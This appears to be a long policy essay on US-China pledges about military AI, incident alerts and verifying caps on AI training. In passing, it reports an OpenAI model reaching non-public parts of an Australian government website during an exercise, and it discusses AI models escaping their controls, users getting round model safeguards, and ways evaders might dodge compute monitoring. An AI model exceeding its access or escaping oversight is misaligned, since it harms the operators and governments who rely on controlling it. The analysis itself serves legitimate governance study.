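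Support from the great powers declined at later summits. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 signed a set of twenty principles, and that the United States and China did not. A government that meant to ignore the principles could have signed them with little consequence, so the two governments may have thought that their own lawyers and officers would take the text seriously. That would be a mildly encouraging sign for such pledges. But they may also have refused for reasons unrelated to AI. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign.

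### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023. They reached no concrete agreement on AI, despite rumours of one, but planned a working group (CNAS 2024). Officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published that wording. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, but Russia had not.

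The Lima sentence is narrower than some earlier versions because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American draft declaration of February 2023 called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Washington dropped the passage from the final declaration, but the Seoul blueprint, which China declined to endorse, contained much the same words. Under the Lima sentence, if an AI system misread radar data and told a president that missiles were coming, the president could order a launch without breaking the promise, because a human would have made the decision.

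Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The Lima statement is consistent with this because it is a political commitment in a summit readout. Few leaders want to give up such an important decision, so the gain from cheating (G) in the earlier model is low, and even a weak promise should hold. The United States also has a domestic reason to keep its promise, because in December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

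For the same reason, the statement probably changed little in either country, much as the germ weapons ban changed little in Washington. But it was the first statement between the two countries to put China on record.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion left out American export controls on chips. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The commitments appear instead in the lists of outcomes that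 each government published afterwards.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the U.S. and Chinese lists, which nearly match. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference looks more like branding than a dispute about which systems the channel covers.

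The US and Chinese accounts differ more on the purpose of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry described the first session that September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

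Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be before one side reports it, or what the other should do next. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably decide that the incident concerned only Australia, or that China should know because the next target might be Chinese.

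In a more specific agreement from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Other countries can also detect radiation from a nuclear accident that a government does not disclose. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. An AI model that escapes its controls inside a company's own network leaves no such trace for outsiders to detect.

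### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his full remarks, in which he then narrowed the promise. He said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the later two might not.

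In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them, though it lists other agreements between the two sides, including an action plan for their relationship. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

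Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have read more into Xi's general words than Xi meant. Either way, the omission weakens the promise. When the United States accused China of commercial hacking in 2018, it could point to a promise Xi had made in public beside Barack Obama. If it accused China of letting software launch an attack, it could cite only an American official's television interview, and China could reply that it had made no such promise.

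The two presidents also disagreed in public about wider rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation of AI. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of nuclear weapons, but armies compete to find and hit targets quickly, and waiting for a person to decide slows them down.

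| Pledge | What a breach would look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | An army fields AI that it has not properly tested or reviewed | Insiders and domestic auditors; foreigners mostly after an accident |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Software can order a nuclear launch without a human decision | A few officers and engineers, and perhaps foreign spies |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A government learns of a serious incident and doesn't report it | Insiders; outsiders only if the effects spread |
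| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | A major operation begins without a human decision | The victim sees the attack, but not whether a person ordered it |

### Why human control is hard to check

An inspector checking any of these promises would first have to look at software settings. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mode and fire by itself in another, with no visible difference on the outside, and its owner can switch modes after the inspector leaves. Armies also have a legitimate reason to want the second mode, since an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A state could build that mode for emergencies and sincerely promise not to use it.

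Procedures are as important as software. Rules of engagement, training and custom determine whether an operator may overrule the machine, and whether a junior officer who does so can expect thanks or punishment. Perry World House similarly argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on the capabilities of any individual model. Foreign inspectors could read the procedures in a manual but could not easily tell whether anybody followed them.

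The time people have to decide may matter most. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado over the Kuwait-Iraq border, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew was formally in control but had little chance to find out that the classification was wrong.

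Pressure can shorten review time further even if the rules don't change. An officer who reviews 30 proposed targets an hour has two minutes for each, but only twelve seconds if the software proposes 300 and the army assigns nobody else to the work. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that staff had often spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender proposed in Gaza. The Israeli army denied that it let a machine identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account became public because they chose to talk, and outsiders still can't settle the dispute.

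Secrecy is stricter around nuclear weapons. Around 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. People who had worked on it said that a small crew in a bunker still had to send the final order, but others have disputed how automatic the system was. If the Soviet Union had made a promise like the Lima statement, the United States would have had great difficulty telling whether it was keeping it.

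Believing a promise of human control can also be dangerous. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system might launch a cyber operation or interfere with a nuclear command network, and that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. If Washington believed that a Chinese officer approved every major operation, it would be more likely to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. False assurance would then lead a state to overreact, rather than relax as in the older cases.

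### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. A group of experts, which works by consensus, took over the talks in 2017. It was instructed to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. By the end of 2025, it had a working text that would ban some of these weapons and restrict others. That September, 42 states said the text was good enough to begin treaty negotiations, but other states would not agree to start them.

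The largest military powers are the main obstacle to an agreement on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

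The negotiators have spent much of their time on what counts as human control. The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the standard in its rules for autonomous weapons. Those rules do not require a person to approve each shot. Other governments want a person to control the choice of target, or at least to limit where and for how long a weapon may search for one. Under the working text, each state would do most of the checking itself, through legal reviews, testing and training. If the states agreed on a treaty, it would therefore probably be unverifiable too, though it would have legal force and give accusers a clearer rule to cite.

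### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues for judging the September measures as confidence-building measures, by whether they make an unintended war less likely, rather than as arms control. A dialogue and an alert channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. She took the same view of cyberspace in the 2018 article she co-wrote as Erica Borghard.

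Her description fits the September measures well. They forbid nothing, so neither side gives up a capability and a cheat would have little to gain. But she wrote it two weeks before Shenzhen. A promise never to start a major operation without a human would limit how states use a military capability, so it would be an arms agreement if China confirmed it.

The argument for the measures is mainly that they require little of either side and might help in a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to regular talks between the US and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments exchange research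 on assessing and reducing risks, without bargaining over concessions. Under this plan, limits on dangerous AI might come later, once the two sides had recovered some trust. One view from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, is that the two governments should start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, since neither wants it.

The record of Chinese–American hotlines is less encouraging. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks, along with other military contacts, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The maritime talks resumed only in April 2024. Channels that close during a dispute are of little use in keeping it from becoming a war. The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable because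 it is part of the trade talks, and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which might be more useful if they finish it.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves an alert and no common idea of how to respond. Without these, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

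A message may also be hard to believe. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unexplained cyber operation from China disrupts American power stations, and American officials think there is a 30% chance that a runaway AI system caused it by accident. Suppose too that China would send an alert after 90% of real accidents, but would also send a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks, as an excuse. An alert would raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident to about 56%, which could well justify waiting before retaliating. Without an alert, their estimate would fall to about 6%. Once the channel existed, silence would therefore look like evidence of a deliberate attack, even if the Chinese government had not yet noticed that anything was wrong.

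So the channel is most useful if each government can find out quickly what its own companies' models are doing. Each can improve this domestic monitoring without the other's permission. A channel that sometimes works seems better than none, as long as officials do not treat silence as proof. It becomes harmful if leaders present it as a limit on military AI, which would be a much stronger measure.

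Perry World House is more hopeful about future agreements. It argues that although AI changes quickly, armies absorb it slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. It also notes that many testing practices are partly public because of AI's commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to secret military programmes. That would help more with promises about testing than with promises about who gives the order to fire.

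### What companies did with their promises

None of the pledges by states has a measurable record of compliance, but a set of pledges by companies does. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no inspector to check compliance. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, label AI-generated content and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

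In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each of the sixteen companies on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Companies also did poorly on giving outsiders a way to find and report flaws.

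The study measured disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its word. A company may guard its weights well while saying little about how, partly because the details could help a thief. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies kept their promises, but a better measure of how often outsiders could tell. Outsiders mostly could not tell whether companies kept their promises on weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should publish how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The study also does not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Some of them already tested their models and paid outsiders to find flaws before 2023.

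Like these companies, states compete, have secrets to protect and tend to promise in general terms. But the companies made their promises to a government that could pass laws against them, whereas China and the United States made theirs to a rival that could not. A company's employees who resign and take their complaints to a newspaper risk much less than an officer who reveals nuclear procedures. Customers can leave, and American regulators can punish deception. These pressures should make companies keep their promises more often than states do, or at least disclose more about whether they have kept them.

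On the other hand, rival states spend billions of dollars watching each other, far more than anyone spends checking whether Salesforce labels its images. A broken promise about nuclear weapons would also matter far more to those states than a missing label. Most of the company commitments involved extra work, such as testing and publishing, which a busy firm may neglect. Under the Lima statement, two governments need only refrain from something neither seems to want to do. Such a promise may hold where a promise to do extra work lapses, but the company scores cannot show whether it will.

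## Which proposed AI limits could do without verification

Most of the AI pledges that states have made since 2023 require little of them. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from similar pledges to a worldwide halt in AI development. Some would have governments tell each other about dangerous incidents. Others would ban particular uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, or keep particular abilities out of AI models, such as helping to make biological weapons. The most ambitious would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

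In the earlier model, an agreement without inspections is worth having if the other side would gain little by breaking it, and one's own side gives up little and stays prepared. It also matters how soon the honest side would discover a breach, because until then the cheater benefits and the honest side has no reason to respond.

| Proposal | Gain from a secret breach | When a breach would show | How the honest side stays prepared |
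|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Small: less embarrassment, a hidden weakness | Soon if the effects spread abroad, otherwise perhaps never | Watches its own networks |
| No AI-run cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Very small in peacetime, perhaps very large at the start of a war | Within minutes if the attack disrupts anything; a quiet intrusion may last for years | Searches its own systems and keeps backups |
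| No AI models that help make biological weapons | Small for a state that already employs microbiologists | Within weeks for a public model, perhaps never for a secret one | Screens orders for DNA, watches for outbreaks, stocks medicines |
| No training above a set size | Possibly decisive | Within months for a large new data centre, perhaps never for a small or disguised one | Keeps chips and researchers ready, which looks like preparing to cheat |

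### Alerts and advance notice

A government that breaks a pledge to report AI incidents avoids some embarrassment and keeps a rival from learning which of its companies lost control of a model. The rival gets no warning, but it is no worse off than it would be without the pledge unless it takes silence as proof that nothing happened. Such an agreement is harder to reach than to maintain. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two governments were discussing alerts amid deep mistrust and accusations of AI theft, though experts saw room for cooperation on weaknesses that both countries share, such as poor cybersecurity.

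Some proposals would have states give notice of their plans as well as of accidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage at which the United States and China would tell each other before starting training runs above an agreed size. Once a year they would also disclose, in confidence, what their most consequential systems are for and where the data centres are. Daley examines a similar arrangement that adds monitoring. He considers advance warning a weaker bargain than a cap, but it lets both sides keep developing AI while reducing the chance of surprise.

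A planned training run is a more valuable secret than an accident. Daley accepts that a country in the lead has no reason to announce its runs if it expects the lead to be lasting and decisive. He also warns that even a series of bare reports may show a rival how quickly a laboratory works through its experiments. Still, notices are useful even if some never arrive, because a government without checks can treat those it receives as a minimum count of its rival's training runs and rely on its spies to find the rest.

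### Attacks on nuclear command systems

In the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would pledge, without verification, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, health networks or election systems. A ban could also cover AI interference with nuclear command networks, a still more dangerous threat that American and Chinese experts have warned about.

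In peacetime, a state has almost nothing to gain from disabling a rival's nuclear command system, because doing so would risk starting the war it most wants to avoid. A state that had already decided to strike first could gain a great deal, but no promise would restrain it. Inspectors probably wouldn't either, since it could prepare the attack on computers they never see. Verification would therefore add little to a ban on such attacks, and it would be almost impossible to arrange. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University, reaches a similar judgement about detailed rules for AI in weapons, which it expects to meet severe political obstacles.

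If a ban covered only "AI-run" attacks on nuclear command systems, a government accused of breaking it could say that its officers had been in charge throughout. As with the Shenzhen understanding, the victim would see the attack but could not tell whether a person or software had ordered it. A ban on disrupting these systems by any means would avoid this argument and would restrict an honest state hardly any more.

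Spying is harder to address because spies and saboteurs use the same hidden access. If the ban covered only disruption, both countries could gain that access and wait, as China appears to have done in American infrastructure. If it covered all intrusion, each would give up intelligence that might reassure it in a crisis. The narrower ban is easier to accept, but a government that signs it should still assume that someone is trying to get into its systems.

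### Models that help make biological weapons

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, fear that AI could let deadly biological capabilities emerge before anyone can confidently say that a weapons programme exists. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is less alarmed, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI helps with their design without making them less likely to infect the attacker. Earlier evidence suggests they are harder to make than Lewis claims, but either view implies that a government with its own laboratories would gain only modestly from AI. Terrorists might gain more, which neither the United States nor China wants.

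Outsiders can check much of this promise without an inspector. If a company sells access to a model, or publishes it for anyone to download, foreign scientists can ask it for dangerous help and see how it responds. They would probably discover a missing safeguard within weeks. But they can learn almost nothing about a model that an army trains and keeps to itself. For those models, a new pledge would add little to the biological weapons ban, which already forbids using them to develop such weapons and is just as hard to verify when the work is secret.

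A government may also promise in good faith that its models will not give dangerous help, and a model may still give it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that users can get round the safeguards of all the leading language models fairly easily. An accuser would have to decide whether such a failure came from bad faith or bad engineering. States would do better to promise certain tests before release, and prompt repairs afterwards, than to promise that no model will ever give dangerous help.

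In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers. The paper proposes turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check through oversight, technical proof or the infrastructure that models run on. For example, nobody can check the claim that a model "will not help terrorists", but two laboratories, one in each country, could give a model the same 500 dangerous requests and compare how many it refused. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders might verify developers' claims, says that developers' reports on themselves don't replace outside checks.

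This also has Chinese support. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to prefer rules it can evade, but Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, calls for rigorous tests before release and records that nobody can secretly alter. Dong notes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. Dong is an academic, and the article doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

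The main objection to checkable claims is that they may all be true while the danger comes from something they don't cover. A government could pass every test on its public models and train another one in secret. The best reply is that a terrorist is much more likely to use a public model, so safer public models are worth having anyway. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods they discuss vary in maturity and need more testing.

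The defences against a breach also help against terrorists and natural epidemics. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, hospitals can watch for unusual outbreaks, and governments can stock medicines. Their wider usefulness ought to make these defences easier to maintain, although American biological defences were poor both before and after the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

### The draft agreement to cap training

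Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop companies from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

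The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training that companies were already doing. The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored building. In 2025, sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars.

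The draft also bans research into better training methods, which would otherwise quickly weaken its cap on chips. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a cluster 27 times smaller could do the same job, and the limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to less than one to stay as strict.

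MIRI makes verification a condition because it expects that neither government would trust the other's word. Scher and colleagues write that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, each would assume the other was hiding some. Vice President J. D. Vance expressed the same doubt when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

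A cap is much harder to accept on trust than a ban on one kind of attack, because the honest side gives up more. In the earlier invented example, the honest side lost 5 by holding back. A country that stops training better models might lose 20, because it gives up commercial, scientific and military uses together, while a country that promises not to attack nuclear command systems might lose only 1. As before, the rival does harm of 50 if it arms, or 100 if the honest side has lowered its guard, and inspection adds a further loss of 5 in secrets.

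| Expected loss (invented figures) | Use ban, restraint costs 1 | Original example, restraint costs 5 | Training cap, restraint costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, rival arms with probability 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pledge without checks (0.6), still prepared | 31 | 35 | 50 |
| Pledge without checks (0.6), guard lowered | 61 | 65 | 80 |
| Inspected agreement (0.3), still prepared | 21 | 25 | 40 |
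| An unchecked pledge pays if the rival's chance of arming falls below | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Without verification, a training cap leaves even a well-prepared country with an expected loss of 50, compared with 40 under no agreement. The cap lowers the expected loss only if it cuts the rival's chance of arming from 0.8 to below 0.4, and the rival has more reason to break this promise than any of the others. The use ban needs to cut that chance by only slightly more than two percentage points. On these figures, a cap with inspection only breaks even when the chance falls to 0.3, so inspection would have to push it lower to make the cap better than no agreement.

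MIRI would reject the assumption that restraint is simply a loss. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000, whoever builds it, and leave aside the ordinary military harm. If both countries race, each has an expected loss of 100. Suppose also that a country loses 20 by stopping. If it stops and the other continues with probability p, its expected loss is 100p + 20, so stopping is better than racing if p is below 0.8. On these assumptions, even an unverified pledge that lowered p to 0.6 would reduce the expected loss from 100 to 80, though inspection would be far better.

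Much of the disagreement over a training cap is therefore about how dangerous the technology is to its own makers, and only partly about whether anyone can detect cheating. People who think the danger is small have good reason to refuse an unverified cap, but those who think it is large should probably prefer a weak cap to none, as long as it doesn't lead governments to stop working on a strong one.

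The MIRI draft also depends on trust more than its authors' condition suggests. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them essential, and want American and Chinese officials to interview some of these researchers. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how to check such bans, raises the concern that publishing the methods could help evaders.

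Under the draft, an executive council must reach consensus to inspect a suspected site. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council. To compensate, each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the joint inspectorate collected.

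### What monitoring chips would reveal

Monitors can detect large data centres. Scher and colleagues note that a site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. 10,000 of these chips alone would draw about seven megawatts. Monitors could compare what they saw with chip makers' sales records, and visit a site described as an aluminium smelter to confirm its use.

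*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cautions that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. The analysis shows that monitors can detect sites of that size, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones because it doesn't establish the smallest site they could find. There is also little research on how well monitors can detect a site when its owner tries to hide it.

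If each H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in a little over two days. A thousand would take just over three weeks and draw no more power than an ordinary factory. Sixteen would take about four years, which is presumably why MIRI wants to monitor almost every cluster. A run a hundred times over the limit would occupy 10,000 chips for seven or eight months, so monitors would be much more likely to catch the most ambitious violations than the modest ones.

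*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides verification into establishing where the chips are, who is using them, and what for. It describes checks on all three that the American government, exporters or outside auditors could have working in about a year. These checks are meant for export controls, under which the seller can set conditions. Those conditions would not apply to a Chinese army data centre full of Chinese chips.

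How the chips are used is the hardest of the three to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring each side to trust the other's processors. It treats these records as raw evidence, so someone would still have to establish that the declared work was the real work and that it was within the rules. Records from a declared site would not reveal an undeclared one, or a finished model that somebody had copied and taken away.

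Daley adds that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal, from harmless-looking records, how reliable a country's chips are or how fast it could expand. A government that fears this will release less data, the other side will be less certain, and politicians who dislike the agreement will demand more access. He wants methods that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country see what inspectors keep. Recent work has managed this in six limited tasks, but not against a hostile state.

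### How quickly a secret training run would pay

Nitze's test is whether a country could detect a serious breach in time to respond. The faster AI improves, the less time there is. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do AI research by itself, it might produce AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years. A single discovery can also speed up progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

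If a state broke a training cap undetected for six months, and the complying side then needed another six months to confirm the evidence, leave the agreement and start training again, the violator would have a year's head start. If AI help doubled the pace of progress, the violator would make two years' progress at the old pace in that year. For comparison, MIRI's team thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

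This probably overstates what a hidden programme could do. A team hiding a thousand chips would progress more slowly than a leading company with abundant chips and many researchers. Better models also take time to add to military power, because armies have to buy systems, test them and retrain people, which they tend to do slowly.

Cyberattack is the exception, because a new ability to break into computers is useful almost as soon as it exists. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A state with a secret model of that kind could start using it the same week, and the victims might not know for months.

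AI that helps with AI research also makes a cap harder to design. Scher and colleagues wrote that the world must stop before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. After that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. A thousand copies of an existing model working on better training methods may look the same from outside the building as a thousand copies answering customers' questions.

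Faster AI progress has much less effect on the value of hiding an incident. It makes attacks on nuclear command systems more feasible but doesn't make the attacker any safer from retaliation.

### Whether China would sign in order to cheat

Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, think any AI arms agreement with China would be a trap. They argue that Beijing would want one because American courts and officials would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed them in China. They add that a general slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in the best models and chips. They compare such an agreement to the Versailles Treaty, which Germany violated while the other powers knew and did nothing to stop it.

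They also think verification is hopeless, since the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, and access to them over the internet. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years.

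Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, take the opposite view of verification. They hold that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify and independently audit the results. This is plausible for a company whose government wants the audit, but less convincing for a secret government programme. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

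A better reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that their own policy of denying chips to China needs much of the monitoring that a treaty would. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought to use such chips through cloud services. If such leaks make a treaty unenforceable, they also weaken denial. Denial can tolerate some leaks because it only has to slow China down, whereas a cap might fail completely after one successful violation. But the chip tracking that denial requires would also make a cap easier to verify, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

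China's behaviour supports only part of the charge. Its record on commercial hacking gives little reason to trust it to keep a promise it would gain from breaking. But it stayed out of several declarations on military AI that it could have signed and ignored. One explanation is that these texts would not have slowed American companies, so Beijing had nothing to gain by signing. If so, Dodge and Hochberg's warning is sound for training caps but weak for alerts or attacks on nuclear command systems, where the honest side gives up very little that a cheat could exploit.

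### Political conditions and the case for acting early

Lewis doubts that states will agree to many limits on AI. He argues that they reach serious agreements when they share a fear, agree that they must act on it, and keep the number of negotiators small. American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War met all of these conditions after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Today, he thinks, China worries about AI weapons but believes it can manage the risk without a pause, and Russia's thinking is unclear. He also recalls that China, in talks on conventional arms, proposed limits that covered American weapons and spared its own. It could do the same with a cap on training by proposing a limit just above what Chinese companies can afford.

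Lewis published this on 31 August 2026. Less than four weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This shows they can agree on something, but it hardly refutes him. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump accepted the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Lewis's conditions seem necessary for a cap but not for an alert system. The biological weapons ban didn't follow a scare on the scale of the missile crisis either, though it helped that one side had already given up the weapon.

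Shaw and colleagues call for restraint before armies and companies come to depend on a technology, because an agreement that has to wait for a crisis may come too late. In April 2026 they brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers then published seven principles. Two of these are that humans must have meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

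In terms of the figures above, they want states to promise restraint while it means giving up 5, before that rises to 20. The argument is good, and they have reason to doubt that the existing forums will act in time. Negotiators at the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft text and still failed to agree on a final document.

But people know least about a technology when it is new. A principle such as "AI must protect human survival" is so broad that nobody could say when a government had broken it. Early promises can also fail once the weapon proves useful, because governments then give up more by keeping them. States banned gas shells in 1899, and armies used gas on a huge scale sixteen years later. Shaw and colleagues could best answer these objections by choosing acts that will still be unattractive when the technology is better.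 An attack on another country's nuclear command system is probably one such act.

Shaw and colleagues also disagree with Lewis about who should take part in negotiations. They want AI companies to help write the rules, because the companies know what their models can do, often before anyone else. Lewis says that treating companies as equals risks turning negotiations into seminars. Companies are needed for tests of biological abilities, since they hold the models. They matter less for a promise about nuclear command systems, because governments control those systems and would order the attacks.

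### Exit clauses and continued defence

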